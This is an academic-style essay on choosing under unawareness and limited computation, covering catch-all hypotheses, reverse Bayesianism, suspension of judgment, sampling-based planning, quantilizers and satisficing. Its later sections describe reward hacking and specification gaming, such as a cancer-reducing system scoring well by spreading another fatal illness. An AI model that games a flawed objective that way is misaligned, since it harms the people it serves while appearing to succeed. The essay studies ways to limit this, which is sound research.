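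Most of the philosophical argument has been about what probability to give such outcomes. An orthodox Bayesian's probabilities obey the probability calculus, and she revises them only by conditioning on what she learns. She takes the space of possibilities to include everything that could be the case. That space never changes, so a new idea must have been in it all along, inside a catch-all defined only as everything else. Many philosophers have rejected the orthodox view because they see no principled way to set a probability for the catch-all, and Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability".

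De Canson (2024) defends the orthodox view in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replying that one can know a good deal about a catch-all without being able to list what is in it. Someone given a wrapped book may have thought only of novels and poems, but if she knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is probably something else. Physicists who remember how many theories their predecessors abandoned may likewise expect the true theory to be one that nobody has formulated yet. Ordinary hypotheses can be harder to assess than these catch-alls, for instance when a layperson compares two theories of fundamental physics that she doesn't understand.

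Steele and Stefánsson object for a different reason, which is that they doubt an agent can form any idea of all the other ways the world might be. They do allow a more modest catch-all for the possibilities that an agent suspects it has left out, and the walker needs only that.

De Canson's cases show how an agent might set the probability of "something else", but are less useful for setting its utility. The recipient may be almost sure that the book is neither a novel nor a collection of poems and still have no idea whether she will enjoy it. She can't average over kinds of book that she can't name. An agent can sometimes estimate the utility from experience. A builder who has finished many houses knows that surprises usually cost money, and roughly how much. Without such experience the agent has to guess, and a choice that depends on the guess is no more reliable than the guess itself.

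### When a new possibility turns up

Bayesians normally revise their beliefs by conditioning. After an agent learns E, its new probability for B is its old conditional probability of B given E, P(B and E) / P(E). If the agent's model did not include a possibility, P is undefined for it, so the formula cannot be applied.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this case, which they call reverse Bayesianism. In Steele and Stefánsson's formulation, it applies to any two incompatible possibilities A and B that both had positive probability before the discovery. It requires that

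P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ its probability afterwards. The old possibilities give up probability to the new one, but they do so in proportion.

Suppose the trader at the football ground realizes that the match might be called off and gives this a probability of 0.1. If it were called off, the home supporters would stay at home, while the visitors, who have already travelled, would wander around town and buy souvenirs.

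| | Home win | Away win | Draw | Called off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | (not considered) |
| New probability | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| A: home souvenirs | 10 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B: visitors' souvenirs | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

A home win is still one and a half times as likely as an away win. If the trader later hears that the match will go ahead, conditioning restores the old probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so the rule is Bayesian updating run in reverse. Home souvenirs now have an expected utility of 0.9 × 5.0 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, and visitors' souvenirs have 0.9 × 4.7 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.73. The discovery therefore changes the best act from selling home souvenirs to selling visitors' souvenirs. Reverse Bayesianism determined how the old probabilities shrank, but the trader had to get the 0.1 and the two new utilities some other way.

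Steele and Stefánsson object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. In their example, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Somebody then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday. Suppose you had thought an affair four times as likely as an innocent friendship. Reverse Bayesianism would keep that ratio the same, but the ratio should fall, because the party explains why innocent friends would meet in secret.

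A coin example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani, which Steele and Stefánsson also discuss, shows the conflict precisely. You are about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Heads, tails and "lion face up" all have probability 0.5. Then you realize that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay equally likely because the coin is fair. The rule requires heads and "lion face up" to stay equally likely too, but then the lion would be as likely as tails, leaving no probability for Stonehenge.

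A defender of the rule could say that in such cases the agent first becomes aware of the possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then learns something further that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing prompts the second step, though they accept that the rule may hold in the narrower models for which Karni and Vierø devised it. The rule also looks reasonable for the trader, as long as whatever might stop the match would not affect the result if it were played. But a trader who realizes that the pitch may be waterlogged might also realize that mud makes a draw more likely, and should then change the ratios.

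### Suspending judgment

A single discovery reversed the trader's choice. If such discoveries keep reversing an agent's ranking, its current ranking may not deserve any trust. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that this is true of the rankings made by impartial altruists, people who choose by the total consequences of their acts for everyone, however distant in space or time.

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starts with the hypotheses an agent can state, plus a catch-all. Each hypothesis is coarse. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures in which humans keep a small share of the reachable universe and those in which they keep nothing. The agent imagines several more detailed versions of each hypothesis and assigns a value to each version. It can't say precisely how likely these versions are relative to one another, so it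 uses a set S of probability distributions, each compatible with its evidence and principles. An act then has one expected value, EV_p, for each distribution p in S.

Act A is better than act B if and only if EV_p(A) > EV_p(B) for every p in S. If neither act is better than the other, and their expected values aren't equal under every p, the acts are incomparable. Suppose a hypothesis has two detailed versions, and S contains one distribution that gives version 1 a weight of 0.8 and another that gives it 0.2:

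| | Value in version 1 | Value in version 2 | Expected value at 0.8 | Expected value at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 9 | −1 | 7 | 1 |

Act A is better than act C, even though the ranges 2 to 8 and 1 to 7 overlap, because the rule always compares two acts under the same distribution. A and B are incomparable, which is different from the agent being indifferent between them. If the agent were indifferent, adding 0.5 to B's value in both versions would make B the better act, but under this rule the two acts remain incomparable. Oddly, if C stands for doing nothing, A is better than doing nothing and B is not, yet the agent has no reason to choose A over B.

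If the set were narrow, this way of representing vague beliefs would rarely matter, but DiGiovanni argues that for impartial altruists the set is very wide. The possibilities that occur to people are not a random sample. Somebody eager to act may think more readily of reasons in favour, and everyone picks up ideas from friends and reading. An agent could correct for this bias if it knew its direction and size, but DiGiovanni thinks nobody does. He also doubts that it would help to divide the future into exhaustive categories. The number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features that define them, so people can use only a few features. To value a category, they also have to imagine what might happen within it, and they will again leave things out.

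His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals conflict with ours. He considers four long-run futures, multiplies the change that the research makes in each one's probability by that future's value, and adds the results. Two of his combinations are:

| Long-run future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
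|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems disempower humans and settle space | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relatively benevolent humans settle space | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Relatively malevolent humans settle space | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in expected value | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The two estimates differ only in the value given to a future shaped by benevolent humans. DiGiovanni allows any value from 0.2 to 2, a range wide enough to turn a gain into a loss. He acknowledges that he made up the numbers, since his point is that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. If he is right, then from an impartial point of view work on AI control is neither better than inaction, nor worse, nor exactly as good, and an impartial altruist should suspend judgment about it. He expects the same to hold for other attempts to improve the long-run future.

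DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad on net is no reason to assume that they cancel out exactly on average. Any discovery would upset this balance anyway, because a new drawback is evidence about what else the agent may have missed.

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, applies this conclusion only to preferences that rest on an impartial comparison of all the consequences. Honesty and compassion can still guide a person when impartial altruism gives no guidance. The walker and the trader should not suspend judgment either, since people understand how umbrellas and souvenir stalls work and have a long record of choosing well in such matters. For DiGiovanni, suspending judgment is warranted once a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay written in response, objects that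 it is unclear when this starts to happen.

This objection is more pressing because, under the comparison rule, a single distribution that ranks B above A stops A from being better, however many distributions favour A. The result therefore depends heavily on which distributions belong in the set. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have denied that any reasonable set would contain a distribution on which efforts to reduce AI risk do almost no good. In DiGiovanni's figures, the ranking disappears if the ranges are as wide as he supposes, but the figures don't establish that width. He argues for it on the grounds that people understand the far future poorly and that new considerations have often overturned their plans.

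### Unawareness as unfinished computation

Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, proposes a different diagnosis, which treats unawareness in general as a kind of logical non-omniscience: the agent hasn't worked out everything that follows from what it knows. In West's example, somebody campaigns against eating beef. She knows that people who give up beef will partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in bad factory-farm conditions per calorie. A friend points out that the campaign may therefore increase the number of such days. This already followed from what she knew, but she hadn't done the computation that put the two facts together, much as a person asked for the factors of 82,717 has yet to compute them.

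Let v be the agent's current estimate of how much better act A is than act B, with v positive, and let V* be the estimate it would reach after unlimited reflection. West assumes that a rational agent can't predict the direction of its own revisions, which makes its sequence of estimates a martingale. If the agent could foresee that further thought would lower v, it should lower v now. A bookmaker who could foresee such a drift could make money from the agent's bets. Logical induction, a theory of belief for reasoners with limited computation, builds on a similar idea.

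Now let R be the sum of the squares of all future revisions, as the agent currently expects it. In a martingale, the products of different revisions average out to zero, so R is also the variance of V* around v. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that a quantity with variance R falls at least v below its mean. The probability that reflection would end up reversing the agent's preference therefore satisfies

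P(flip) ≤ R / (R + v²) = 1 / (1 + v²/R).

With v = 2 and R = 1, the limit is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, whatever the shape of the distribution. The worst case reaches this limit exactly. If V* is 0 with probability 0.2 and 2.5 with probability 0.8, its mean is 2, its variance is 1, and the chance of a reversal is 0.2. If V* followed a bell curve with the same mean and variance, that chance would be only about 0.02. With R = 16, the limit rises to 0.8, which gives little reason for confidence in the ranking.

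An agent can therefore keep deliberating until the limit is as low as it wants, as long as R shrinks. West expects R to shrink mainly because large considerations tend to come first. Someone choosing between two research projects will first consider how useful the results would be and how soon they would arrive, and will consider which project a friend finds cooler much later, if at all. Suppose the squares of the coming revisions are likely to be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to R = 1. After three more revisions, the remaining squares add up to 1/8, and if v is still 2, the limit has dropped from 0.2 to about 0.03. An unexpectedly large revision should raise the agent's estimate of R again.

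West's practical example is chess, where every consequence of a move follows from the rules and the position, so a player who overlooks a reply has always left some computation undone. The leading chess engine, Stockfish, uses several rules of thumb to decide when to stop searching, and one of them depends on how often its preferred move has changed. In West's case, the engine switches from a knight move to a bishop move in the sixteenth round of search, so it searches for longer. It switches back in the eighteenth round. By the twentieth, the knight move has come out best three times in a row, and the engine plays it. Frequent switches suggest that more computation is still valuable. DiGiovanni also takes past reversals as a sign of more to come, but Stockfish's programmers found a way to use that sign to decide when to stop.

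### How far the reply reaches

In the discussion below West's essay, Pedro Afonso objected that chess is a poor model for the far future. Modern engines judge positions well because their developers trained them on many games, and new positions usually resemble the old ones. An engine can fail spectacularly when a position doesn't. West answered that Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but he conceded that the estimate of R depends on the distribution and warrants some scepticism. He also said the analogy would be weaker if Stockfish's rule worked only because of a finely tuned standard for how many switches are too many, and he suggested varying the engine's settings to test this.

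The concession matters a lot, because an agent can estimate R only from past revisions. If future revisions resemble past ones, the estimate may be good. But revisions can also shrink because the agent keeps consulting the same few sources, and then a low R reflects a narrow search. DiGiovanni's worry about biased sampling also applies here. Real people who think first of arguments for acting may well revise downwards predictably, which violates the martingale assumption. To correct for this, they would need to know how strong the bias is.

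West says that his limit concerns the agent's own reflection on the information it has. If the friend who likes one of the projects later becomes an influential politician, his opinion may turn out to have mattered most, but the agent was still right, given what it knew, to leave it until last. West adds that there may be no useful limit for someone who thinks of a new consideration every day that wildly changes their estimates. In the examples of reversals he finds most convincing, people lacked important facts, and he attributes these cases to ordinary uncertainty about the world. An early industrialist with unlimited time to think would probably not have arrived at the greenhouse effect without new observations, so West's method helps more with unfinished computation than with restricted awareness.

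DiGiovanni could accept the inequality and still suspend judgment. West assumes that the agent has a definite v, which DiGiovanni denies for impartial altruists. Even with v fixed at 2, if the evidence is consistent with any R between 0.2 and 16, the limit on the chance of a reversal could be anything from 0.05 to 0.8. West considers it progress that the question is now how large R is relative to v, since some answers would justify acting and others would not. Chess programmers can test their answer over many games, but nobody has a comparable record of where reflection on the far future eventually leads.

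## Sampling outcomes and options instead of listing them

The trader who remembered average takings from past matches was relying on a sample. An agent without such memories can make its own sample if it has a simulator, a program that takes an act and returns one possible outcome, drawn according to its probability. In Monte Carlo estimation, the agent runs the simulator many times for an act and averages the utilities of the outcomes. Plain averaging misled the trader when it gave home and away wins equal weight, but it is correct here because more likely outcomes come up more often and so get their proper weight.

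### How many samples an agent needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, shows how far such an average can stray. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the n samples are independent, the probability that the average misses the true expected utility by t or more is at most

2 · exp(−2nt²).

With t = 0.1 and n = 185, this comes to 2 · exp(−3.7), or about 0.049, so 185 samples give an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The number of possible outcomes doesn't appear in the formula. If somebody can simulate a patient's surgery, 185 samples work equally well whether it could turn out in a thousand ways or 10^15.

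Greater precision takes many more samples because t is squared. Keeping the error within 0.01 takes 18,445 samples. Adding acts raises the number of samples needed per act much less. With ten acts, 300 samples each are enough to keep all ten estimates within 0.1 simultaneously, again with 95% confidence. The act with the highest estimate is then at most 0.2 worse than the best one, by the same argument that limited the loss from rough categories to 2d.

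### Rare outcomes

Suppose one outcome of an act has probability 0.001. The chance that 185 independent samples all miss it is 0.999^185, or about 83%. The agent needs 2,995 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

This does little harm as long as utilities stay between 0 and 1, since an outcome with probability 0.001 can then change the expected utility by at most 0.001. But if the rare outcome is a disaster with utility −1000, it lowers the act's expected utility by 1, as much as the whole range of ordinary outcomes, and most samples of 185 miss it. Hoeffding's inequality still holds if the agent allows for the wider range, but the number of samples needed grows with the square of the range. Keeping the error to at most 0.1 would now take about 185 million samples.

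An agent that knows which outcomes would be disastrous can make its simulator produce them more often and reduce their weight in the average to compensate. This still takes many draws if there are many kinds of disaster. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a paper on training with an imperfect reward, proves that covering K separate kinds of failure takes on the order of K log K draws, even from a source that produces only failures, because the later draws mostly repeat failures already seen. Seeing all of 100 equally likely kinds takes 519 draws on average. Sampling also can't reveal an outcome that the simulator can't produce, so unawareness remains a problem.

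### Sampling a tree of plans

An agent that plans several steps ahead has to sample at every step. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, show how to do this without going through all the states. Their algorithm needs only a simulator that takes a state and an act and returns a reward and a random next state. From the current state, it tries each of k acts C times. From each resulting state it again tries every act C times, and so on for H steps. It gives the states at the end of the tree a value of 0 and works backwards with

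V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · (average of V_(h−1) over the C sampled next states) ].

Here V_h(s) is the estimated value of state s with h steps to go. The agent takes the act with the highest estimated value at the root, observes the resulting state, and builds a new tree from that state.

With 5 acts, 10 samples of each and 4 steps, the tree has (5 × 10)^4 = 6.25 million leaves, whether the robot has a thousand possible states or infinitely many. Ten samples give a poor estimate of where an act may lead, but the agent needs only the average value of the resulting states, which is much easier to estimate. Discounting multiplies the error from the level below by γ, so if sampling adds an error of at most λ at each level, the error at the root is at most λ / (1 − γ), plus a term for rewards beyond the last step.

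The running time grows as (kC)^H, which is exponential in the number of steps, H. The guarantee that Kearns and colleagues prove also requires far more computation than is practical. Suppose there are 5 acts, rewards are at most 1, γ = 0.9, and the agent is willing to lose 1 out of a possible 10. Their formulas then require 79 steps and about 57 billion samples of each act at every state, which makes a tree with roughly 10^905 leaves. The tree with 6.25 million leaves lacks this guarantee. If rewards are the same at every step, its 4 steps cover only 34% of the discounted total.

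No algorithm can avoid the exponential growth without further assumptions. To prove this, Kearns and colleagues imagine a tree of two-way choices with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing along the way indicates which leaf it is, so any planner with only a simulator has to try on the order of 2^H paths. Real problems usually provide more information, and Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation. An agent can take fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. With γ = 0.9, reducing the samples per act from 10 at the root to 8, 7 and 5 below it cuts the number of leaves from 6.25 million to 1.75 million. The agent can also merge nodes at the same depth that represent the same state, or replace the zeros at the leaves with rough estimates of the rewards that follow.

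Monte Carlo tree search goes further by using early results to choose where to sample next. It simulates one course of events at a time, each time adding a node to the tree, estimating the value there and updating the averages along the path. In the version that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006, the search picks the act with the highest m + c · √(ln N / n) at each node, where m is the act's average result so far, n the number of times the search has tried it, N the number of visits to the node, and c a constant. Suppose that c = 1 and that after 100 visits one act has an average of 0.6 from 80 tries and another has 0.5 from 20. The scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so the search tries the second act next, despite its lower average, because it has tried that act less often. Over time most samples go to the promising acts, and the tree grows deep there and stays shallow elsewhere.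 In the tree with a single rewarded leaf this doesn't help, since all the averages are zero until the search happens to find the reward.

### Sampling options

These planners still try every act at least once in the states they examine, which is impossible for an agent choosing among 6 × 10^16 routes through 20 towns. But an agent can sample options too. If it draws 59 routes at random and keeps the shortest, there is a 95% chance that this route is among the best 5% of all routes, however many routes there are. This result concerns only the route's rank, so a route in the best 5% may still be very bad if nearly all routes are terrible.

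Agents rarely start out equally likely to propose every option. A driver thinks of familiar roads first, and a language model asked for plans proposes some far more often than others. An agent's default distribution, p0, gives the probability that it would propose each option before weighing them. Thinking shifts these probabilities to a new distribution, p, that favours better options. Ortega and Braun base their theory of bounded rationality on the idea that a choice takes more computation the further p is from p0.

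*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the form of this information-processing penalty from three conditions. The penalty for narrowing the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, rises as that probability falls, and adds up over successive steps. If an agent narrows its options to a tenth and then to a tenth of that, the probabilities multiply to 1/100 while the penalties add. Only a logarithm turns products into sums, so narrowing to a set with probability r carries a penalty of −(1/β) · log r. Here β sets the exchange rate between information and utility, and a higher β means a smaller penalty for the same narrowing.

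For an agent that ends with probabilities p, the cost becomes 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p0, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The agent should then choose p to maximize

Σ p(x) · U(x) − (1/β) · Σ p(x) · log[ p(x) / p0(x) ], summed over every option x.

To find the best p, let Z = Σ p0(x) · exp(βU(x)) and define p*(x) = p0(x) · exp(βU(x)) / Z. Taking logarithms gives U(x) = (1/β) · (log[ p*(x) / p0(x) ] + log Z). Substituting this into the objective leaves

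(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · Σ p(x) · log[ p(x) / p*(x) ].

The last sum is the divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only if p equals p*. The best p is therefore p*, which is proportional to p0 · exp(βU). As β approaches zero, the agent follows its default, and as β grows without limit, it always picks the best option.

Take four equally likely options, one with utility 1 and the others with utility 0, and let β = 2. The rule gives the good option a probability of e² / (e² + 3), or 71%, and does better after costs than either extreme:

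| | Expected utility | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Follow the rule | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Always pick the best | 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

### Drawing until one is accepted

Computing Z would mean going through all the options, which is what the agent can't do. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, avoid this with a method known as rejection sampling. The agent draws an option x from its default and accepts it with probability

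exp(β · (U(x) − U*)),

where U* is the highest utility any option can have. If it rejects x, it draws again. The probability of drawing x and then accepting it is p0(x) · exp(βU(x)) divided by a constant, so the options it accepts follow p* exactly.

In the example, the agent always accepts the good option and accepts each of the others with probability e^(−2), about 0.135. A draw is therefore accepted with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.135 = 0.35. The agent needs 2.8 draws on average and chooses the good option 71% of the time (0.25 / 0.35). It can evaluate draws in parallel because it never compares one option with another. Ortega and colleagues describe an accepted option as satisficing, although the standard for acceptance varies at random from one draw to the next.

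The agent has to know U*, or at least an upper limit on it. If it sets U* to 2 in the example, the probabilities stay correct but the average number of draws rises from 2.8 to 21. If it sets U* to 0, it accepts its first draw, and the chance of getting the good option drops to 25%.

The number of draws depends on how utilities are spread over the default, and splitting options more finely doesn't change it. If each of the four options came in a thousand equally good variants, the agent would still need 2.8 draws. But if only one of a million equally likely options were good, an agent with β = 2 would stop after about 7 draws, almost always with a bad option. To get the good one half the time, it would need a β of about 13.8 and 500,000 draws.

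That case also shows a weakness in how the theory measures computation. The divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, but the computation needed to run the sampler grows with every draw. An agent that uses a fixed amount of computation per draw would therefore be following the wrong objective. Gottwald and Braun treat the divergence as one of many possible measures of computation, and suggest that it may represent the part that no cleverer strategy could avoid. One cleverer strategy is to search a sorted list by halving it at each step, which can find one item in a million with about 20 comparisons and is far more efficient than random draws from an unsorted default.

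### Best-of-n selection

A simpler method needs no upper limit on utility. The agent draws n options from its default, evaluates them all and takes the best. In the example with four options, best-of-3 finds the good one 58% of the time (1 − 0.75³). Rejection sampling did better with slightly fewer draws on average, but only because it used the fact that no option has a utility above 1.

The gains from a larger n soon diminish. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard result that, when utilities follow a bell curve, the best of n draws is on average at most √(2 · log n) standard deviations above the mean. The actual averages are about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

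In a softened version of this method, the agent draws n options and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(βU). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that as n grows, the distribution of the chosen option approaches p*, which is proportional to p0 · exp(βU), and that the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. So an agent can approximate the information-theoretic rule without knowing the highest possible utility.

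More draws can also make the choice worse if the agent's utility function is slightly wrong. Suppose an agent ranks options by a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score equals the true utility except in the top 5%, where options score highly because of a flaw in the score and are worth nothing. A single draw has an expected true utility of 0.45. Picking the highest-scoring of 4 draws raises this to 0.62, but with 10 draws it falls to 0.52 and with 50 to 0.07, because the winner is more likely to come from the flawed 5%. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses this pattern, in which true reward rises with the number of draws up to some threshold and then declines.

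### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015 for agents with flawed utility functions. A quantilizer ranks the options by expected utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the probability in a default distribution, and draws at random from those in proportion to their default probabilities. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system whose task is to reduce cancer. Its utility function might give a high score to increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, so that fewer people live to get cancer. A maximizer would take that option if it scored highest, but a quantilizer probably would not if such options were rare in the default distribution.

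The guarantee follows in one line. A quantilizer gives no option more than 1/q times its default probability. So if c(x) is the harm from option x, and harm is never negative,

expected harm = Σ p(x) · c(x) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p0(x) · c(x).

With q = 0.1, expected harm is at most 10 times the default's. If the default proposes some disastrous plan once in 10,000 draws, the quantilizer picks it at most once in 1,000 choices. This limit holds even if the quantilizer's utility function ranks that plan highest and the quantilizer doesn't know the plan is disastrous.

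Similarly, best-of-n can make no option more than n times as likely as the default did, because an option can win only if it is drawn, and the chance that n draws include it is at most n times its default probability. The same limit applies to any method that returns one of its own draws, with n replaced by the average number of draws. In the rejection sampler's example, the good option's probability rose from 25% to 71%, a factor of 2.8, which is also the average number of draws.

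A quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility for a given limit on this factor, because it gives the best options as much probability as the limit allows. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks, on average, an option at the 95th percentile of the default, while best-of-10 averages the 91st. But using a quantilizer requires finding where the top tenth begins. An agent can estimate this by drawing, say, 1,000 options and choosing at random among the best 100, which takes a hundred times as many evaluations as best-of-10.

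### What the guarantees assume about the default

If the default does little harm, ten times that harm is still small, but these methods can't make a dangerous default safe. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly if ordinary options tend to have very good or very bad effects. Such a default may be harmless on average only because the good and bad effects cancel out, and a quantilizer may select the options with bad effects.

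Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what this does to the guarantee. He splits the true value of an option into the utility the agent knows about and an unmodelled part. Suppose the unmodelled part averages at least −k under the default and never exceeds c for any option. A quantilizer's true expected value can then fall short of its known expected utility by at most

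k/q + c · (1 − q)/q.

With q = 0.1, k = 0.1 and c = 0, the shortfall is at most 1. If unmodelled benefits can reach 0.5, the shortfall may be 5.5, because large benefits in the 90% of the default that the quantilizer discards may have offset large harms in the 10% that it keeps. If there is no limit on unmodelled benefits, the guarantee no longer holds. Carey also shows that an agent risks an unlimited loss if it ever picks an option with zero probability under the default, since the default provides no evidence about that option.

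Repeated choices can weaken the guarantee. An agent that quantilizes ten successive choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of ten options up to 10^10 times as likely as the default would. If the harms of the choices add up, the total is still at most ten times the default's. But if ten steps that are harmless on their own are disastrous in combination, the guarantee is almost useless.

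Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the reward differed from the real aim: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. The robot, for instance, earned reward for leaning forward, although the aim was to travel. In all three tasks, agents trained to maximize the reward exploited the flaw and did worse than the quantilizers. Human demonstrations served as the default. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation of them in the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. The programs had to learn the default from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated true quantilizers.

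The default also limits how much good these methods can do. If an excellent plan comes up once in a million draws from the default, the agent needs about a million draws to find it. The factor in the guarantee is then also a million, which is too large to rule out a disastrous plan that is just as rare.

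## Stopping at the first option that is good enough

Best-of-n selection requires an agent to evaluate n options, even if the second is excellent. An agent that evaluates options one at a time can stop as soon as it finds one that is good enough. Simon set out this rule in his 1955 paper and called it satisficing in a 1956 paper.

### Aspiration levels

A satisficing agent's aspiration level is the standard an option must meet for the agent to accept it. In Simon's example, a house seller considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it. One objection is that the seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that offers may come one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A chess player has all the options available at once, but still generally plays a forced mate once they find it, without checking whether another move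 also mates.

The rule also works when options have several features that the agent can't measure on a single scale. A job seeker may set separate minimums for salary, climate and pleasantness of the work, then accept the first job that meets them all. They don't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth.

If the aspiration level is fixed, an agent may find that no option is satisfactory, or that nearly every option is. Simon let the level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. He called this "a vague principle" and gave no formula. He described agents as more persistent when they respond to failure more by widening the search and less by lowering their standards.

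### The reservation value

An agent that knows what an evaluation costs and how good options tend to be can calculate the best level. Suppose that it holds an option worth z and can evaluate another at cost c. The new option is worth x. If x is greater than z, the agent gains x − z, and otherwise it keeps what it has and gains nothing. The reservation value is the z at which the expected gain equals the cost:

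E[max(x − z, 0)] = c.

Let values be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let each evaluation cost 0.02. The next option beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. The equation becomes

(1 − z)² / 2 = 0.02, so z = 0.8.

With 0.7 in hand, one more evaluation gains 0.045 on average and is worth its cost. With 0.9 in hand it gains only 0.005.

One option in five reaches 0.8, so the agent needs five evaluations on average, which cost 0.1. The options it accepts average 0.9, and the net value is 0.8. The net value equals the level because an agent holding exactly z doesn't mind whether it stops or goes on, so going on must itself be worth z. Other rules do worse:

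| Rule | Average evaluations | Average value of the choice | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 0.5 or more | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Accept 0.8 or more | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Accept 0.95 or more | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| Take the best of 6 | 6 | 0.857 | 0.12 | 0.737 |

The best fixed batch size is six, but it still requires more evaluations than the 0.8 rule and ends with a worse option, because the agent keeps going after a very good draw and stops after six poor ones. The table also shows that setting the standard too high can be a worse mistake than setting it too low.

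The level stays at 0.8 throughout the search because the prospects from continuing are always the same, but a deadline changes them. In an appendix, Simon works out the acceptance price for a house that the owner must sell by a certain day, working backwards from the last day. On each earlier day, the seller should accept any offer above the average price they can expect by waiting. Suppose that one offer arrives each day for five days, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal probability. On the last day the seller has to take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so on the fourth day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. The same reasoning gives $16,250 for the third day, about $16,950 for the second and about $17,420 for the first. The acceptance price falls as the deadline approaches, even though the seller has learned nothing new about the market.

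### Options that differ

In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman extended the calculation to options with different costs and different chances of success. Each option i has a reservation value z_i, which solves the equation E[max(x_i − z_i, 0)] = c_i. The agent examines the options in descending order of reservation value. It stops when the best value it has found is at least as high as every remaining reservation value, and takes the option with that value.

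Suppose a programmer wants to speed up a slow program and each attempt costs 0.1. A routine fix is certain to be worth 0.7. A complete redesign is worth 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The routine fix has a reservation value of 0.6, since 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the redesign has one of 0.75, since 0.4 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.1. The programmer should therefore try the redesign first, although its expected value is only 0.4. If it works, it is worth more than the routine fix's reservation value, so the programmer stops. If it fails, the programmer can still make the routine fix. This order has an expected net value of 0.66, compared with 0.62 for making the routine fix first and then trying the redesign, and 0.60 for making only the routine fix.

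Weitzman's rule favours options with uncertain values because the agent can discard a bad result and keep a good one. The rule is optimal only if the values are independent, the agent can go back to an earlier option, and it can't take an option it hasn't examined. If a failed redesign were a sign that the routine fix would fail too, examining options in order of reservation value might no longer be best.

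### Optimal search or a different idea

The reservation value gives the aspiration level a precise meaning, so many economists treat satisficing as optimal search by an agent for which each evaluation uses resources. Simon knew the calculation and didn't think it replaced his rule. A seller can use an acceptance price without further information, but needs nearly complete knowledge of how offers will be distributed in every future period to work out the best price. He suggested that a seller without this knowledge would start with a high price, watch the offers, and gradually adjust the price "without ever making probability calculations".

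The difference matters when the agent is wrong about the distribution. Suppose that an agent believes values run from 0 to 1 and sets its level at 0.8, but the best options are really worth less than 1. Compare it with an agent that starts at 0.8 and lowers its level by 0.02 after every rejection. Neither can go back to an option it has turned down, and each evaluation again costs 0.02. Their net values are:

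| True range of values | Level fixed at 0.8 | Level falling from 0.8 | Best level for the true range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0 to 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 0 to 0.75 | never stops | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The falling level makes the agent 0.01 worse off if its beliefs were right, but prevents an endless search if they were badly wrong. The step of 0.02 is arbitrary, and a much larger one would make the agent settle too soon.

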